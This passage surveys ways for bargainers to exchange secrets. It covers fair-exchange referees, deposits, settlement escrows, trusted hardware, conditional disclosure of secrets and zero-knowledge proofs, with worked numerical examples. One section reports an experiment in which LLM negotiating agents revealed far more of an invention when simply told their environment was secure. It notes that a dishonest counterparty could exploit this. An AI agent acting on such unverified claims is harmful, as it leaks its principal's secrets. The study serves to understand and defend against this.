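The simplest remedy is a third party that collects both secrets, checks them and passes them on. This referee has to take part in every exchange, and it sees everything unless the parties encrypt what they send. In 1998 Asokan, Shoup and Waidner published an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, which needs the referee only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. A simplified version for the two firms would work as follows:

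1. The manufacturer sends its figures in a form that only the referee can decrypt, with a proof that the encrypted file contains what it promised.
2. The rival checks the proof and sends its estimate of the savings.
3. The manufacturer sends the rival its figures in readable form.

If the manufacturer skips the last step, the rival takes the encrypted file and its own estimate to the referee. The referee decrypts the file for the rival and passes the estimate to the manufacturer. If the rival never sends its estimate, the manufacturer can ask the referee to cancel the exchange, and the referee will then refuse to decrypt the file. If the rival has already gone to the referee, the manufacturer receives the estimate instead. Either firm can therefore end the exchange fairly without the other's help, which is also a key feature of Asokan and colleagues' protocol.

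Instead of its estimate, the rival could offer a signed contract that commits it to a pricing formula or to leaving the supplier alone. The manufacturer would release its figures only after the contract was binding.

The firms still have to trust the referee, because a dishonest one could decrypt the file for the rival at any time. They also need a way to check what is in the file. Anyone can verify a digital signature mathematically, but sales figures need something like an auditor's signature. Otherwise, the rival might trade a true estimate for invented numbers. The details are also easy to get wrong. Researchers who later checked Asokan and colleagues' protocol with automated software found that a dishonest participant could produce inconsistent versions of the contract, and they proposed a correction.

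### Deposits and automatic payments

A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, can also act as a referee by holding money and paying it out according to a fixed rule. It cannot hold secrets, though, because anyone can read it.

To sell a secret this way, the seller sends the buyer an encrypted file and publishes a *hash* of the key, a short code that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse. The seller also proves that the key unlocks the promised information. The buyer then locks the payment on the blockchain, which releases it to the seller if the seller publishes the matching key before a deadline and otherwise refunds the buyer.

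When both sides have secrets, each can lock up a deposit, which it forfeits to the other if it doesn't publish its own key by a deadline. A party that sees the other's key first can still withhold its own, but only by giving up its deposit. Suppose the rival would gain $2 million by reading the manufacturer's books and then withholding its own key, and the manufacturer would lose $5 million. Any deposit above $2 million should deter the rival, but it would take $5 million to fully compensate the manufacturer if the rival withheld its key anyway. Some firms could not afford such deposits, and no sum would compensate a country that lost a war because its enemy had found its weak point.

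Deposits can work when people choose to use them. In *Efficiency in the trust game*, Bracht and Feltovich (2007) tested deposits in an experiment where one player decided whether to invest with another, who could share the proceeds or keep them. Before the first player decided, the second put some money in escrow and would lose it if they kept the proceeds. When players chose a deposit large enough to support an efficient equilibrium, the outcomes were efficient.

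### Offers that stay secret unless they cross

Bargainers who mainly want to hide how much they would accept need only a simple third party. In *Settlement Escrows*, Miller and Gertner (1994) propose that a court clerk or private agent collect secret offers from the two sides of a lawsuit. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the third party keeps the offers secret and does not say whether either side made one.

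In ordinary negotiations, a plaintiff who demands a modest sum suggests that the case is weak, and the defendant can respond with a lower offer. With an escrow, the defendant learns of the modest demand only if the offers cross, and by then the case has settled.

To illustrate Miller and Gertner's model, suppose the damage is equally likely to be any amount from $50,000 to $150,000. Only the plaintiff knows the amount, and a court would award exactly that. Each side spends $5,000 on the first stage of the lawsuit and another $10,000 if there is a trial. The plaintiff can make a demand at the start, and the defendant can make a final offer after the first stage.

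Without an escrow, nobody settles at the start. Suppose plaintiffs with damages of up to $60,000 demanded $65,000. The defendant would realise that their cases were weak, spend $5,000 on the first stage and then offer $50,000. All would accept, because a trial would cost them another $10,000, so the defendant would pay $55,000 in total instead of $65,000. Plaintiffs therefore make no early demands that the defendant would accept. His best final offer is $60,000, which the 20% of plaintiffs with damages below $70,000 accept, while the other 80% go to trial.

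With an escrow, there is an equilibrium in which the defendant and all plaintiffs with damages of up to $60,000 submit $65,000. A defendant who withheld his offer would no longer find out which plaintiffs had weak cases, so he could not single them out for lower offers later. The 10% of cases with the lowest damages settle immediately.

If the defendant submits $65,000 and hears nothing, he can still conclude that the damage is above $60,000, so he raises his final offer to $70,000. Another 20% of plaintiffs accept this, so trials fall from 80% to 70% of cases. No plaintiff does worse than before, and the defendant's average cost, including his legal fees, falls from $113,000 to $112,500. But the escrow helps only if each side expects the other to use it, because neither gains by submitting an offer alone.

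If an escrow fails, the parties can still bargain as usual, whereas the procedures in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem require them to give up that option. Miller and Gertner expect an escrow to cost very little, although they acknowledge that some people might sue just to get an offer.

*Settlement escrows* (Babcock and Landeo, 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory bargaining game based on this model. When one side had private information, adding an escrow significantly increased the share of cases that settled. It also improved outcomes, measured as a percentage of the true damage. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) says the results support the standard theory but also suggest that fairness and the limits of people's reasoning affected how they bargained.

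People may not bargain honestly even when honesty is their best strategy. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) studied a game in which buyers and sellers make simultaneous offers and receive a bonus for reaching a deal. If the bonus is large enough, each player does best to offer their true value, whatever the other does. Many players still shaded their offers, with buyers bidding below their true value and sellers asking above theirs.

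An escrow also cannot resolve disagreements that do not come from secrets. Landeo describes a 1995 experiment in which Babcock and others gave pairs of students identical files about a motorcycle accident and a claim for $100,000. The students had six five-minute rounds to settle, and each failed round cost $5,000 of the experiment's money. Students who learned which side they were on before reading the file settled more slowly and less often than those who learned it afterwards, apparently because they read the evidence in their own favour.

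### Conditions written as programs

A bargainer can write its condition for sharing a secret as a computer program and let the other side inspect it, but the code may contain the secret and may not be the code that runs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secret in separate modules, which works best when the secret is only an input. Country 2 could write the same program whichever site is its weak point, publish it, and enter the location later. A neural network may not keep the two separate, because what it has learned about the secret can be spread across the same weights that determine its strategy.

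They also suggested putting copies of the agents in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out withheld information. For a secret as small as country 2's, the deletion could itself reveal the answer. Country 1's copy could read the location and attempt a forbidden message only if the weak point was at the first site, so country 1 would learn the location from whether the box had deleted its contents. To prevent this, the copies could inspect each other's strategies before any secrets entered the box, and refuse to continue with a copy that would do this.

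DiGiovanni and Clifton stress that the box makes no strategic decisions, so it is not a mediator. Both sides must still trust it to keep their secrets and deliver the results, which makes it the kind of trusted participant that Garbinato and Rickebusch proved necessary.

*Secure multi-party computation* could provide some of the box's protection without a trusted machine. It lets several parties compute a result from their inputs while keeping those inputs private. For example, three firms can find their total sales by splitting each firm's figure into random pieces. A firm with sales of 7 might split them into 20, −16 and 3, keep one piece and give one to each of the others. Each firm adds up the pieces it holds and announces the subtotal. The subtotals add up to total sales, but no single piece reveals anything about the figure it came from. Comparing or multiplying hidden numbers takes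 more messages, but in principle the parties can run any program this way. A plaintiff and a defendant could use this method, instead of an escrow agent, to find out whether their offers cross.

The method hides the inputs but doesn't check whether they are true, so a weak country could still enter "strong" unless inspectors had certified its army. The last message also remains a problem because, with only two parties, one can learn the result first and then quit, as Cleve's theorem implies. Larger groups can avoid this if most of their members are honest, because the others can finish the computation without a member who quits. DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention blockchain contracts that keep their inputs private, which could be combined with deposits to penalise quitting.

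### A sealed box in hardware

Running a large AI model through secure multi-party computation is much slower than running it normally. A *trusted execution environment* is more practical. It is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that the rest of the machine, and even the machine's owner, can't read its contents.

Such hardware can also show which program it is running, which is called *attestation*. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a private key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The two bargainers can read the program's source code in advance, compute its hash and compare that with the signed one. If the hashes match, each side knows which code is running and sends in its secret, encrypted so that only the attested program can read it.

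The bargainers must now trust the chip manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such hardware for negotiations. It acknowledges that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use, could defeat the hardware, and it recommends extra protection against physical access.

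The hardware does not solve the problem of the last message either. A rival that owns the hardware might receive its own result and then cut the connection before the manufacturer receives anything. Stephenson and colleagues therefore have a blockchain contract release the secret and the payment together.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* applies this hardware to Arrow's problem of selling information that a buyer cannot judge without seeing it. A non-disclosure agreement offers limited protection because an inventor has to detect misuse and then prove it in court. Stephenson and colleagues cite research by Dushnitsky and Shaver on 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many partnerships never form because entrepreneurs fear investors will copy their ideas.

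In their model, an investor can use whatever the inventor shows him without paying for it. Suppose an idea would be worth $10 million with the investor's backing and $4 million if the inventor developed it alone. The inventor shows the investor nothing and develops the idea alone, so he gets $4 million and the investor gets nothing.

With trusted hardware, each side sends an AI agent to negotiate in the sealed environment. The investor gives his agent a spending limit, and the inventor's agent reveals the whole idea to the investor's agent. If both agents accept a price, the investor receives the idea and pays the inventor. Otherwise the environment deletes the idea and the record of the negotiation. If the agents divide the extra $6 million equally, the price is $7 million and the investor gains $3 million. In general, with an equal split, an inventor who could earn a fraction α of the idea's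 full value alone receives (1 + α)/2 of that value. Human negotiators could not do this, because they cannot forget an idea when a deal falls through.

The inventor could instead prove selected facts about the idea without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know what to ask. For example, proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol suggests a forklift, but an elephant also meets both conditions. An agent that sees the whole idea can work out which questions matter. Proving even one fact can also reveal useful information. During the Second World War, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

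The investor's agent must judge what the idea is worth, and it may make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues consider an agent that aims for the right price but misses it by a random amount. They scale values so that the best idea is worth 1, and they set the price at 60% of an idea's value. With no spending limit, the investor gains on average as long as the largest possible error is below 0.4. A spending limit raises this threshold to 0.6.

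They conclude that such safeguards preserve most of the benefit, but their own assumptions make this doubtful. The inventor's agent rejects any payment even slightly below the agreed share. If the investor's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much, half the deals fail. Tolerating small shortfalls would save many of these deals, though it might encourage investors to underpay on purpose.

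### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how much a secret can be worth before the companies that run the hardware would be tempted to steal it. They suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that at least *k* of them must collude to read it. Suppose *k* providers steal a secret worth *V* and share the proceeds equally. They are caught with probability *p*<sub>k</sub>, in which case each loses *C*. Theft does not pay if

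(1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>) × *V*/*k* ≤ *p*<sub>k</sub> × *C*.

The largest secret they can be trusted with is therefore worth *k* × *C* × *p*<sub>k</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>). In the paper's example, there are five providers and any three can reconstruct the secret. A provider acting alone would be caught only 0.5% of the time, but three together would be caught about 4.4% of the time, because larger conspiracies are easier to notice. Each would lose $7.5 billion if caught, so the limit is about $1 billion. Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

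| Arrangement | Chance of being caught | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | $38 million |
| Three must collude, each as likely to be caught as if acting alone | 1.5% | $341 million |
| Three must collude, and larger conspiracies are easier to notice | 4.4% | $1.04 billion |

The $7.5 billion penalty is a fifth of the estimated value of the whole market for such services, which assumes that a provider caught stealing would lose all of that business. If it lost only a tenth as much, every limit in the table would be a tenth as high. Stephenson and colleagues, some of whom work for an investment firm and blockchain companies, call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". The calculation also assumes that a thief cares only about money, but a government at war might force providers to hand over a secret whatever it cost them.

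If an idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor can reveal part of it and keep the rest, but this doesn't work for a secret that cannot be divided, such as the location of a weak point.

### Whether AI agents trust the box

A secure box is of little use if the agents inside will not disclose anything. A language model cannot observe the hardware it runs on, so it has to rely on its input for information about its surroundings. Bottazzi and Park (2026) took up this problem in *Security awareness in LLM agents* after testing sealed negotiations in the board game Diplomacy. They had expected AI players to form more alliances when nobody outside could see failed talks, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

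Bottazzi and Park then asked ten language models to act for an inventor and answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. They told some agents that the environment was not secure and others that it was. Some of the latter could also use a tool that reported whether the attestation had passed or failed. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Over 2,000 runs, the average scores were:

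| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.303 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after an unsupported claim of security. A successful attestation had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163, and GPT-4o also revealed much less.

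The unsupported claim is more worrying for an inventor, because just telling the models that they were in a secure environment raised disclosure by almost half, and a dishonest investor could easily say the same. Sealed negotiations also depend on full disclosure, but even after a successful attestation, average disclosure was less than half of the maximum.

The experiment did not use real secure hardware, and the tool only returned "true" or "false", so it tested how models respond to a report about security, not whether they can check one. An inventor can have ordinary software verify the attestation before giving the agent the secret, which would protect even a gullible agent from a fake environment. The agent would still have to be willing to reveal the secret once inside, and many agents in this experiment were not willing to.

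## What does the cryptographers' conditional disclosure of secrets add?

An escrow agent, a referee or a secure processor has to check whether a bargainer has met a condition before releasing a secret. Cryptographers have a method called *conditional disclosure of secrets*, or CDS, for sending a secret in two pieces that together reveal it only if the condition holds, so nobody has to check. CDS is much older than DiGiovanni and Clifton's theory of bargaining, and it leaves out much of what bargainers worry about.

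### Protecting a database from its customers

Gertner, Ishai and colleagues designed CDS for companies that sell information (*Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes*, 1999). An investor may want to look up a share price without telling the seller which company interests him. *Private information retrieval* allows this by storing copies of the database on several computers that do not communicate. The investor sends each computer a query that looks random on its own, then combines the answers to work out the entry he wants.

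These schemes protected the customer but not the seller. With the best two-computer scheme of the time, a customer could extract on the order of a hundred entries from a database of a million while paying for one. The computers can prevent this by disguising their answers with shared random numbers. In one of Gertner and colleagues' schemes, the disguise works as long as the customer sends the same number to several of the computers. A dishonest customer could send them different numbers undetected, because each computer has only the number it received. With CDS, the computers answer in a form that the customer can read only if the numbers match.

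### Correctness and privacy

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob each send Carol one message, without talking to each other. Alice holds a number *x* and the secret *s*, and Bob holds a number *y*. Alice and Bob also share some random numbers that Carol cannot see. Carol already knows *x* and *y*, but not *s*. A function *f*(*x*, *y*) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The protocol is *correct* if Carol can work out *s* from the two messages whenever *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1. It is *private* if, whenever *f*(*x*, *y*) = 0, each pair of messages is equally likely under every secret. Carol then learns nothing about *s*, however powerful her computer is. Some protocols allow a small error in either property. Applebaum, Arkis and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets*, show that if both errors are at most one third, the senders can reduce them exponentially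 with only a linear increase in message length.

### Releasing a secret if two numbers match

Suppose Carol should learn the secret only if *x* = *y*. A small version of one of Gertner and colleagues' protocols uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Alice and Bob share two random numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 10. Alice sends *s* + *ax* + *b*, and Bob sends *ay* + *b*. Carol subtracts Bob's message from Alice's and gets

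*s* + *a*(*x* − *y*),

which equals *s* if *x* = *y*.

Let *s* = 7, *a* = 4 and *b* = 9. If *x* and *y* are both 3, Alice sends 7 + 12 + 9 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. Bob sends 12 + 9 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. Carol computes 6 − 10 = −4, which equals the secret, 7, modulo 11.

If *y* is 5 instead, Bob sends 20 + 9 = 29, which is 7, and Carol's subtraction gives 10. She learns nothing about the secret from this. The same two messages would result from a secret of 0 with *a* = 6 and *b* = 10, or a secret of 1 with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. For any possible secret, Carol can solve for *a* by dividing by *x* − *y*, which is possible because 11 is prime and *x* − *y* is not zero. Bob's message then determines *b*. Each of the eleven possible secrets therefore fits the messages with exactly one of the 121 equally likely pairs of random numbers.

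The number *b* hides *a*. Without it, Bob would send 4 × 5 = 20, and Carol, who knows that *y* is 5, could divide by 5 to find *a* and then work out the secret. For the same reason, the senders must never reuse their random numbers. If Bob reused his to send a second message for *y* = 6, he would send 4 × 6 + 9 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11. Carol could subtract his first message from his second to find that *a* is 4, and then recover the secret even though neither 5 nor 6 matched Alice's number.

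Senders can also combine conditions. Suppose the small manufacturer wants to release its order book only if its rival has both accepted a pricing formula and promised to leave the supplier alone. It can split the secret 7 into two random pieces, such as 9 and 9 (which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11), and release one piece under each condition. If either condition would be enough, it can send the whole secret under each one separately. Applebaum and colleagues also show how to turn a protocol for any condition into one for its opposite.

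### What different conditions cost

To test whether two inputs match, each sender needs a message only as long as the secret, even if the inputs are long contracts. In Gertner and colleagues' protocol, the shared random numbers are twice as long as the inputs or the secret, whichever is longer. Hasegawa and Mataraarachchi (2026), in *New lower bounds for CDS and f-routing*, describe a version for a one-bit secret that uses fewer shared random bits. The senders encode their inputs so that different inputs differ in many places, and then use only the digits at a few random positions. The number of shared random bits grows only with the logarithm of the inputs' length, but there is a small chance that different inputs agree at all those positions and the secret leaks. Hasegawa and Mataraarachchi prove that no protocol with such errors can use fewer shared random bits, apart from a constant factor.

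A condition with no simple pattern can require far more communication. In one general method, Alice and Bob share a random bit for every value *x* could take. Bob sends Carol the bits for all the values that would satisfy the condition, given his *y*. Alice adds the bit for the actual *x* to her one-bit secret and sends Carol the result. Carol can recover the secret only if Bob has sent her the bit Alice added. With 20-bit inputs, Bob may have to send about a million bits to release that one-bit secret.

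The table shows how many bits the senders need in total to release a one-bit secret when each input has *n* bits.

| Condition | Bits sent |
|---|---|
| The inputs match | 2 |
| Any formula that uses "and", "or" and "not" and mentions the input bits *S* times | at most *S* + 1 |
| Any condition, with the method just described | up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 |
| Any condition, with the best linear protocols | on the order of 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> |
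| Any condition, with the best known protocol | 2<sup>*O*(√(*n* log *n*))</sup> |
| The hardest conditions, with no errors allowed | at least 0.99*n* |

In a linear protocol, the senders can only multiply secret and random numbers by amounts that depend on their inputs, then add the results. Liu, Vaikuntanathan and Wee (2017), in *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets via Non-Linear Reconstruction*, went beyond this limit by using techniques from private information retrieval. The communication their protocol needs still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, whereas the lower bound proved by Applebaum and colleagues is only proportional to *n*. Applebaum's 2020 lecture, *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets*, lists the size of this gap as an open problem.

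Long secrets take less communication per bit. The 2017 paper shows that the senders' communication can be proportional to *n* per bit of the secret for any condition, and Applebaum's lecture reports a later improvement to at most three bits from each sender per bit of the secret. But the secret has to be enormous. In the 2017 construction, three-bit inputs require a secret of 2<sup>64</sup> bits, or more than two million terabytes.

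Releasing a secret under a condition can take much less communication than finding out whether the condition holds. In Applebaum and colleagues' example, Alice's and Bob's inputs together determine a list of *n* numbers between 1 and *n*. Either all the numbers are different, or each number on the list appears exactly twice. Carol should learn a one-bit secret only in the second case. If the secret is 0, Alice and Bob show her a number from a random place on the list. If it is 1, they show her a random number between 1 and *n*. When all the numbers on the list are different, these look the same to her. When each appears twice, half of the possible numbers are missing from the list, and if Carol sees one of those, she knows that the secret is 1. A few repetitions make her almost certain either way. The messages grow only with the logarithm of *n*, but Alice and Bob would have to exchange at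 least about *n*<sup>1/3</sup> bits to find out which kind of list they have.

Quantum physics can reduce the communication needed in some cases. *Comparing classical and quantum conditional disclosure of secrets* (Girish, May and colleagues, 2025) considers two *n*-bit inputs that are either identical or differ in exactly half of their bits, where Carol should learn the secret only if they differ. If the protocol must never fail when she is entitled to the secret, ordinary senders need a number of bits proportional to *n*, while senders who share entangled particles need a number proportional to log *n*. They measure the particles to turn their inputs into much shorter strings that match exactly when the originals do, and then use ordinary CDS. When small errors are acceptable, the paper gives only preliminary evidence of a quantum advantage, a protocol for one problem that uses far less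 communication than any known classical one.

Bargainers rarely need such unusual conditions. Checking whether a rival has signed a particular contract is an equality test, so the resources CDS requires would not be the obstacle.

### Releasing a secret to whoever has the evidence

Alice needs a partner who shares her random numbers and keeps them from Carol, and a bargainer may not have such a partner. In a two-party version, the recipient learns the secret only if they have a valid *witness*, which is evidence that proves a statement and that a computer can check. The statement might be that an auditor has certified sales above $5 million, and the witness would be the signed accounts. The sender does not see the witness.

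Applebaum's lecture explains how to do this with *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender offers two messages and the recipient chooses one to receive. The sender does not find out which one, and the recipient learns nothing about the other. The sender prepares two messages for each bit of the witness, one for 0 and one for 1, and the recipient picks the message that matches each bit. The sender designs the messages as a CDS protocol with one sender per bit, so the chosen messages reveal the secret if the chosen bits form a valid witness and reveal nothing otherwise.

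The same exchange can serve as a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody of a statement without revealing anything else. The party asking for the proof uses a random number as the secret. If the other party can send the number back, it either had a valid witness or guessed the number, and the chance of guessing a 20-bit number is about one in a million. This simple version is safe only if the party asking for the proof is honest, because rigged messages could make the reply depend on part of the witness. Applebaum notes that cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, can prevent this.

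In many protocols, the sender does not need proof that the condition is met, and Applebaum and colleagues describe CDS as a lightweight alternative to zero-knowledge proofs for such cases. Gertner and colleagues' databases, for example, answer queries without requiring proof that they are honest, but in a form that is useless to a dishonest customer. The drawback for a bargainer is that the sender does not learn whether the recipient could read the answer. A manufacturer that wanted to know whether its rival had the evidence would have to ask for the secret number back.

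Two-party CDS gives up the unconditional privacy of the original. In *Oblivious Transfer is in MiniQCrypt* (2020), Grilo, Lin and colleagues use CDS as a component in a larger protocol. They point out that oblivious transfer cannot be secure against unlimited computing power, even with quantum communication, so its security has to rely on some problem being too hard to solve. In 2019, Döttling, Garg, Goyal and Malavolta introduced *laconic* CDS, whose messages stay short even when the evidence takes a long time to check.

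A sender can avoid most of the back-and-forth with *witness encryption*, which encrypts a message so that anyone with a valid witness (evidence that a set condition is met) can decrypt it. *Secret-Sharing for NP* (2014) uses witness encryption to divide a secret among a group so that some of the members can recover it only if they also have a witness showing that they are entitled to it. If no valid witness exists, learning anything about the secret is computationally infeasible.

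That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the manufacturer locks its order book to the statement "there is a valid signature by the rival on this contract", the guarantee does not apply. With ordinary digital signatures, some string of digits would pass as the rival's signature even if the rival had never signed, so the statement is true from the start. The manufacturer needs the lock to stay closed to anyone who does not have the signature. The version with oblivious transfer does this, because the recipient has to choose its messages according to the bits of a valid witness.

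### How the two kinds of conditional disclosure differ

| | CDS | DiGiovanni and Clifton's commitment game |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a secret? | One or both senders, but not the recipient | Every player |
| Who checks the condition? | Nobody, because the messages are useless unless it holds | Each player's device, which reads the other devices |
| Is disclosure mutual? | No | Yes, if the devices match |
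| Can the condition cover future conduct? | Only through a commitment that somebody else enforces | Yes, because a device also fixes its owner's later actions |
| Does the theory model incentives? | No | Yes |

The senders in CDS are on the same side. Gertner and colleagues' computers hold copies of the same database, and only the customer might cheat. If the rival were one of the senders, it would know the shared random numbers and could unlock the manufacturer's secret even if the condition was not met. The definition also assumes that the senders follow the instructions. It does not cover whether Alice would gain by sending a false secret, or whether Carol would want to meet the condition.

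Still, CDS could carry out the disclosure half of a device in the folk theorem. Such a device discloses its owner's type only if the other player has submitted one specific device. This is the condition *x* = *y*, where *x* is the code of the required device and *y* is the code of the submitted one. The privacy of CDS would also keep a punisher's type hidden, as the theorem requires. A small error would do little harm: for the two countries, a CDS protocol with a 1% chance of leaking the weak point's location would raise what country 1 expects from a punitive war only from 0.4 to 0.401.

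### A reciprocal exchange built from CDS

Two firms could, for example, use CDS to exchange secrets as follows. Each firm files its signed terms at a different public office, perhaps in its own country. Let *x* be a number that stands for the manufacturer's terms and *y* the number for the rival's. Suppose each firm tells the other what it has filed. The manufacturer shares the random numbers *a* and *b* with the office that keeps the rival's terms. The rival shares two other random numbers, *c* and *d*, with the office that keeps the manufacturer's terms.

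1. The manufacturer sends the rival *s* + *ax* + *b*, where *s* is its secret. The rival sends the manufacturer *t* + *cy* + *d*, where *t* is the rival's secret.
2. Both firms confirm to both offices that they have received these messages.
3. One office sends the rival *ay* + *b*, and the other sends the manufacturer *cx* + *d*.

With the earlier numbers, and *t* = 2, *c* = 3 and *d* = 5, the manufacturer receives 5 and 3 if both firms have filed terms numbered 3. It subtracts to get 2, the rival's secret, and the rival recovers 7 as before. If the rival has filed terms numbered 5, the manufacturer gets 8 and the rival gets 10, and neither learns anything about the other's secret. A firm that quits after the first step gains nothing, because the first messages are unreadable without the offices' help.

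The two firms still depend on the offices. An office that revealed *a* and *b* to the rival would give away the manufacturer's secret, and if only one office completed the last step, only one firm would learn anything. The offices must also refuse to send a second message if a firm changes its terms, since two messages with the same random numbers reveal everything. If the firms were willing to let a single office see both sets of terms, they would not need CDS, because that office could hold a key to each firm's encrypted file and release both keys if the terms matched. CDS is useful here only because it lets each office work without seeing the other firm's terms or either secret.

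As in other exchanges of sales figures, an auditor would have to certify both secrets. Each firm would also have to prove that its first message contained the certified figures, because the arithmetic works just as well with invented ones.

The arrangement also lacks the response part of the folk theorem's devices. The rival's filed terms may include a promise to leave the supplier alone, but CDS can only ensure that the rival signs the promise before learning the supplier's name, and a court has to enforce it. A rival that refuses to sign anything doesn't get the manufacturer's figures but faces no other penalty, so the exchange attracts only firms that expect to gain more from it than from bargaining without it.

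## Can a party prove its strength without exposing its weakness?

Country 2 keeps inspectors out because anyone who measures its army will also find its weak point. A conditional device reveals both the army's strength and its weak point, but only after country 1 has committed not to attack. With a zero-knowledge proof, country 2 could prove that its army is strong without revealing where the weak point is.

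### Marbles in a bag

In a zero-knowledge proof, a *prover* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). A proof is *complete* if the verifier almost always accepts a true statement from an honest prover. It is *sound* if the verifier almost always rejects a false statement, however the prover cheats. It has *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers test for zero knowledge by asking whether the verifier could have made up a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one. If he could, he learned nothing from the real exchange beyond the truth of the statement.

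In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with two bags of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both bags contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
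2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in these two buckets and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

If the bags hold the same number of marbles, the totals match and the proof is complete. If one bag holds 30 marbles and the other 40, Alice can pass only by preparing a pair of buckets that differ by ten marbles and hoping Bob leaves that pair unopened, which happens one time in ten. If they run the procedure three times, with new buckets each time, her chance of passing every round falls to one in a thousand.

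Bob learns almost nothing about how many marbles the bags hold because the random number hides it. Suppose each bag holds at most 100 marbles and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999,999. In all but one case in 10,000, Bob counts a total that would be equally likely whatever the bags held.

Alice has to fill the buckets before Bob chooses, because if she could adjust the last pair afterwards, she could always cheat. In a digital proof, a *cryptographic commitment* replaces the filled bucket. It is a number that hides a value from everyone else and prevents the person who made the commitment from later claiming it contained a different one.

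### Ten brigades at two sites

Commitments let country 2 prove the size of its army. Suppose a strong army has ten brigades and a weak one has eight. Either way, three brigades guard the weak point and the rest guard the other site. Country 2 is strong, with seven brigades at the first site and three at the second. To commit to a number *m*, it picks a random number *r* from 0 to 10 and publishes

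2<sup>*m*</sup> × 3<sup>*r*</sup> (modulo 23),

which means the remainder after division by 23. This is a toy version of a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991.

1. For the first site, country 2 picks *r* = 4 and publishes 18. For the second, it picks *r* = 9 and publishes 6.
2. It announces that the army has ten brigades. It also adds its two random numbers to get 13, and announces the remainder after division by 11, which is 2. The remainder is enough because powers of 3 repeat every eleven steps modulo 23.
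3. Country 1 multiplies the two commitments. It gets 108, which is 16 modulo 23. It then computes 2<sup>10</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup>, which is also 16 modulo 23, and accepts.

The check works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the two commitments is a commitment to the total. But country 1 cannot tell which site has three brigades. If the first site had three and the second had seven, random numbers of 10 and 3 would have produced the same published figures.

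A weak country 2 could pass off eight brigades as ten only if it knew which power of 2 equals 3 modulo 23. The answer is easy to find with numbers this small: 2<sup>8</sup> is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and no ordinary computer could find the answer in a reasonable time.

Country 2 can now disclose its strength without revealing where to strike, so it no longer needs country 1 to promise not to attack. As DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, unraveling can then prevent the war without conditional disclosure. But to get more than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, a strong country 2 would still need country 1 to commit to an offer before seeing proof of that strength.

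A party can use a zero-knowledge proof instead of conditional disclosure when the fact that shows its strength can be separated from the fact that exposes its weakness. The small manufacturer could cryptographically commit to every entry in its accounts, have an auditor sign the commitments, and prove its total sales without revealing its supplier's name.

### When the two facts cannot be separated

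A proof hides everything except the statement and whatever the verifier can infer from it. Suppose country 1 knows that strong armies have their weak point at the first site 80% of the time, and weak armies have theirs at the second site just as often. Before any proof, the two sites are equally likely. After a proof of strength, country 1 is 80% sure of the first site. This is above the two-thirds it needs to make attacking worthwhile, and an attack is worth 0.04 to it on average. A strong country whose weak point is at the first site would then get 0.3 by proving its strength and 0.6 by fighting, even though the proof worked as intended.

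In other cases, the other side needs the dangerous fact to set a price. Suppose the manufacturer is worth $9 million if its only supplier will stay in business and $3 million if it won't, and the rival thinks both equally likely. The owner could prove that the manufacturer has orders and a five-year contract with the supplier, but neither would show that the supplier will survive that long, and the rival cannot investigate the supplier without its name. The rival will therefore pay at most $6 million. An owner with a sound supplier would do better to reveal the name once the rival had signed an agreement not to approach the supplier, so conditional disclosure is still useful here.

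Proofs also go out of date. Country 2 could prove that it has ten brigades, then disband two the next day. Country 1 could prove that it has no troops near either site, then send some later. A proof can support an agreement about future conduct by showing that both sides are complying now, but somebody still has to enforce the agreement.

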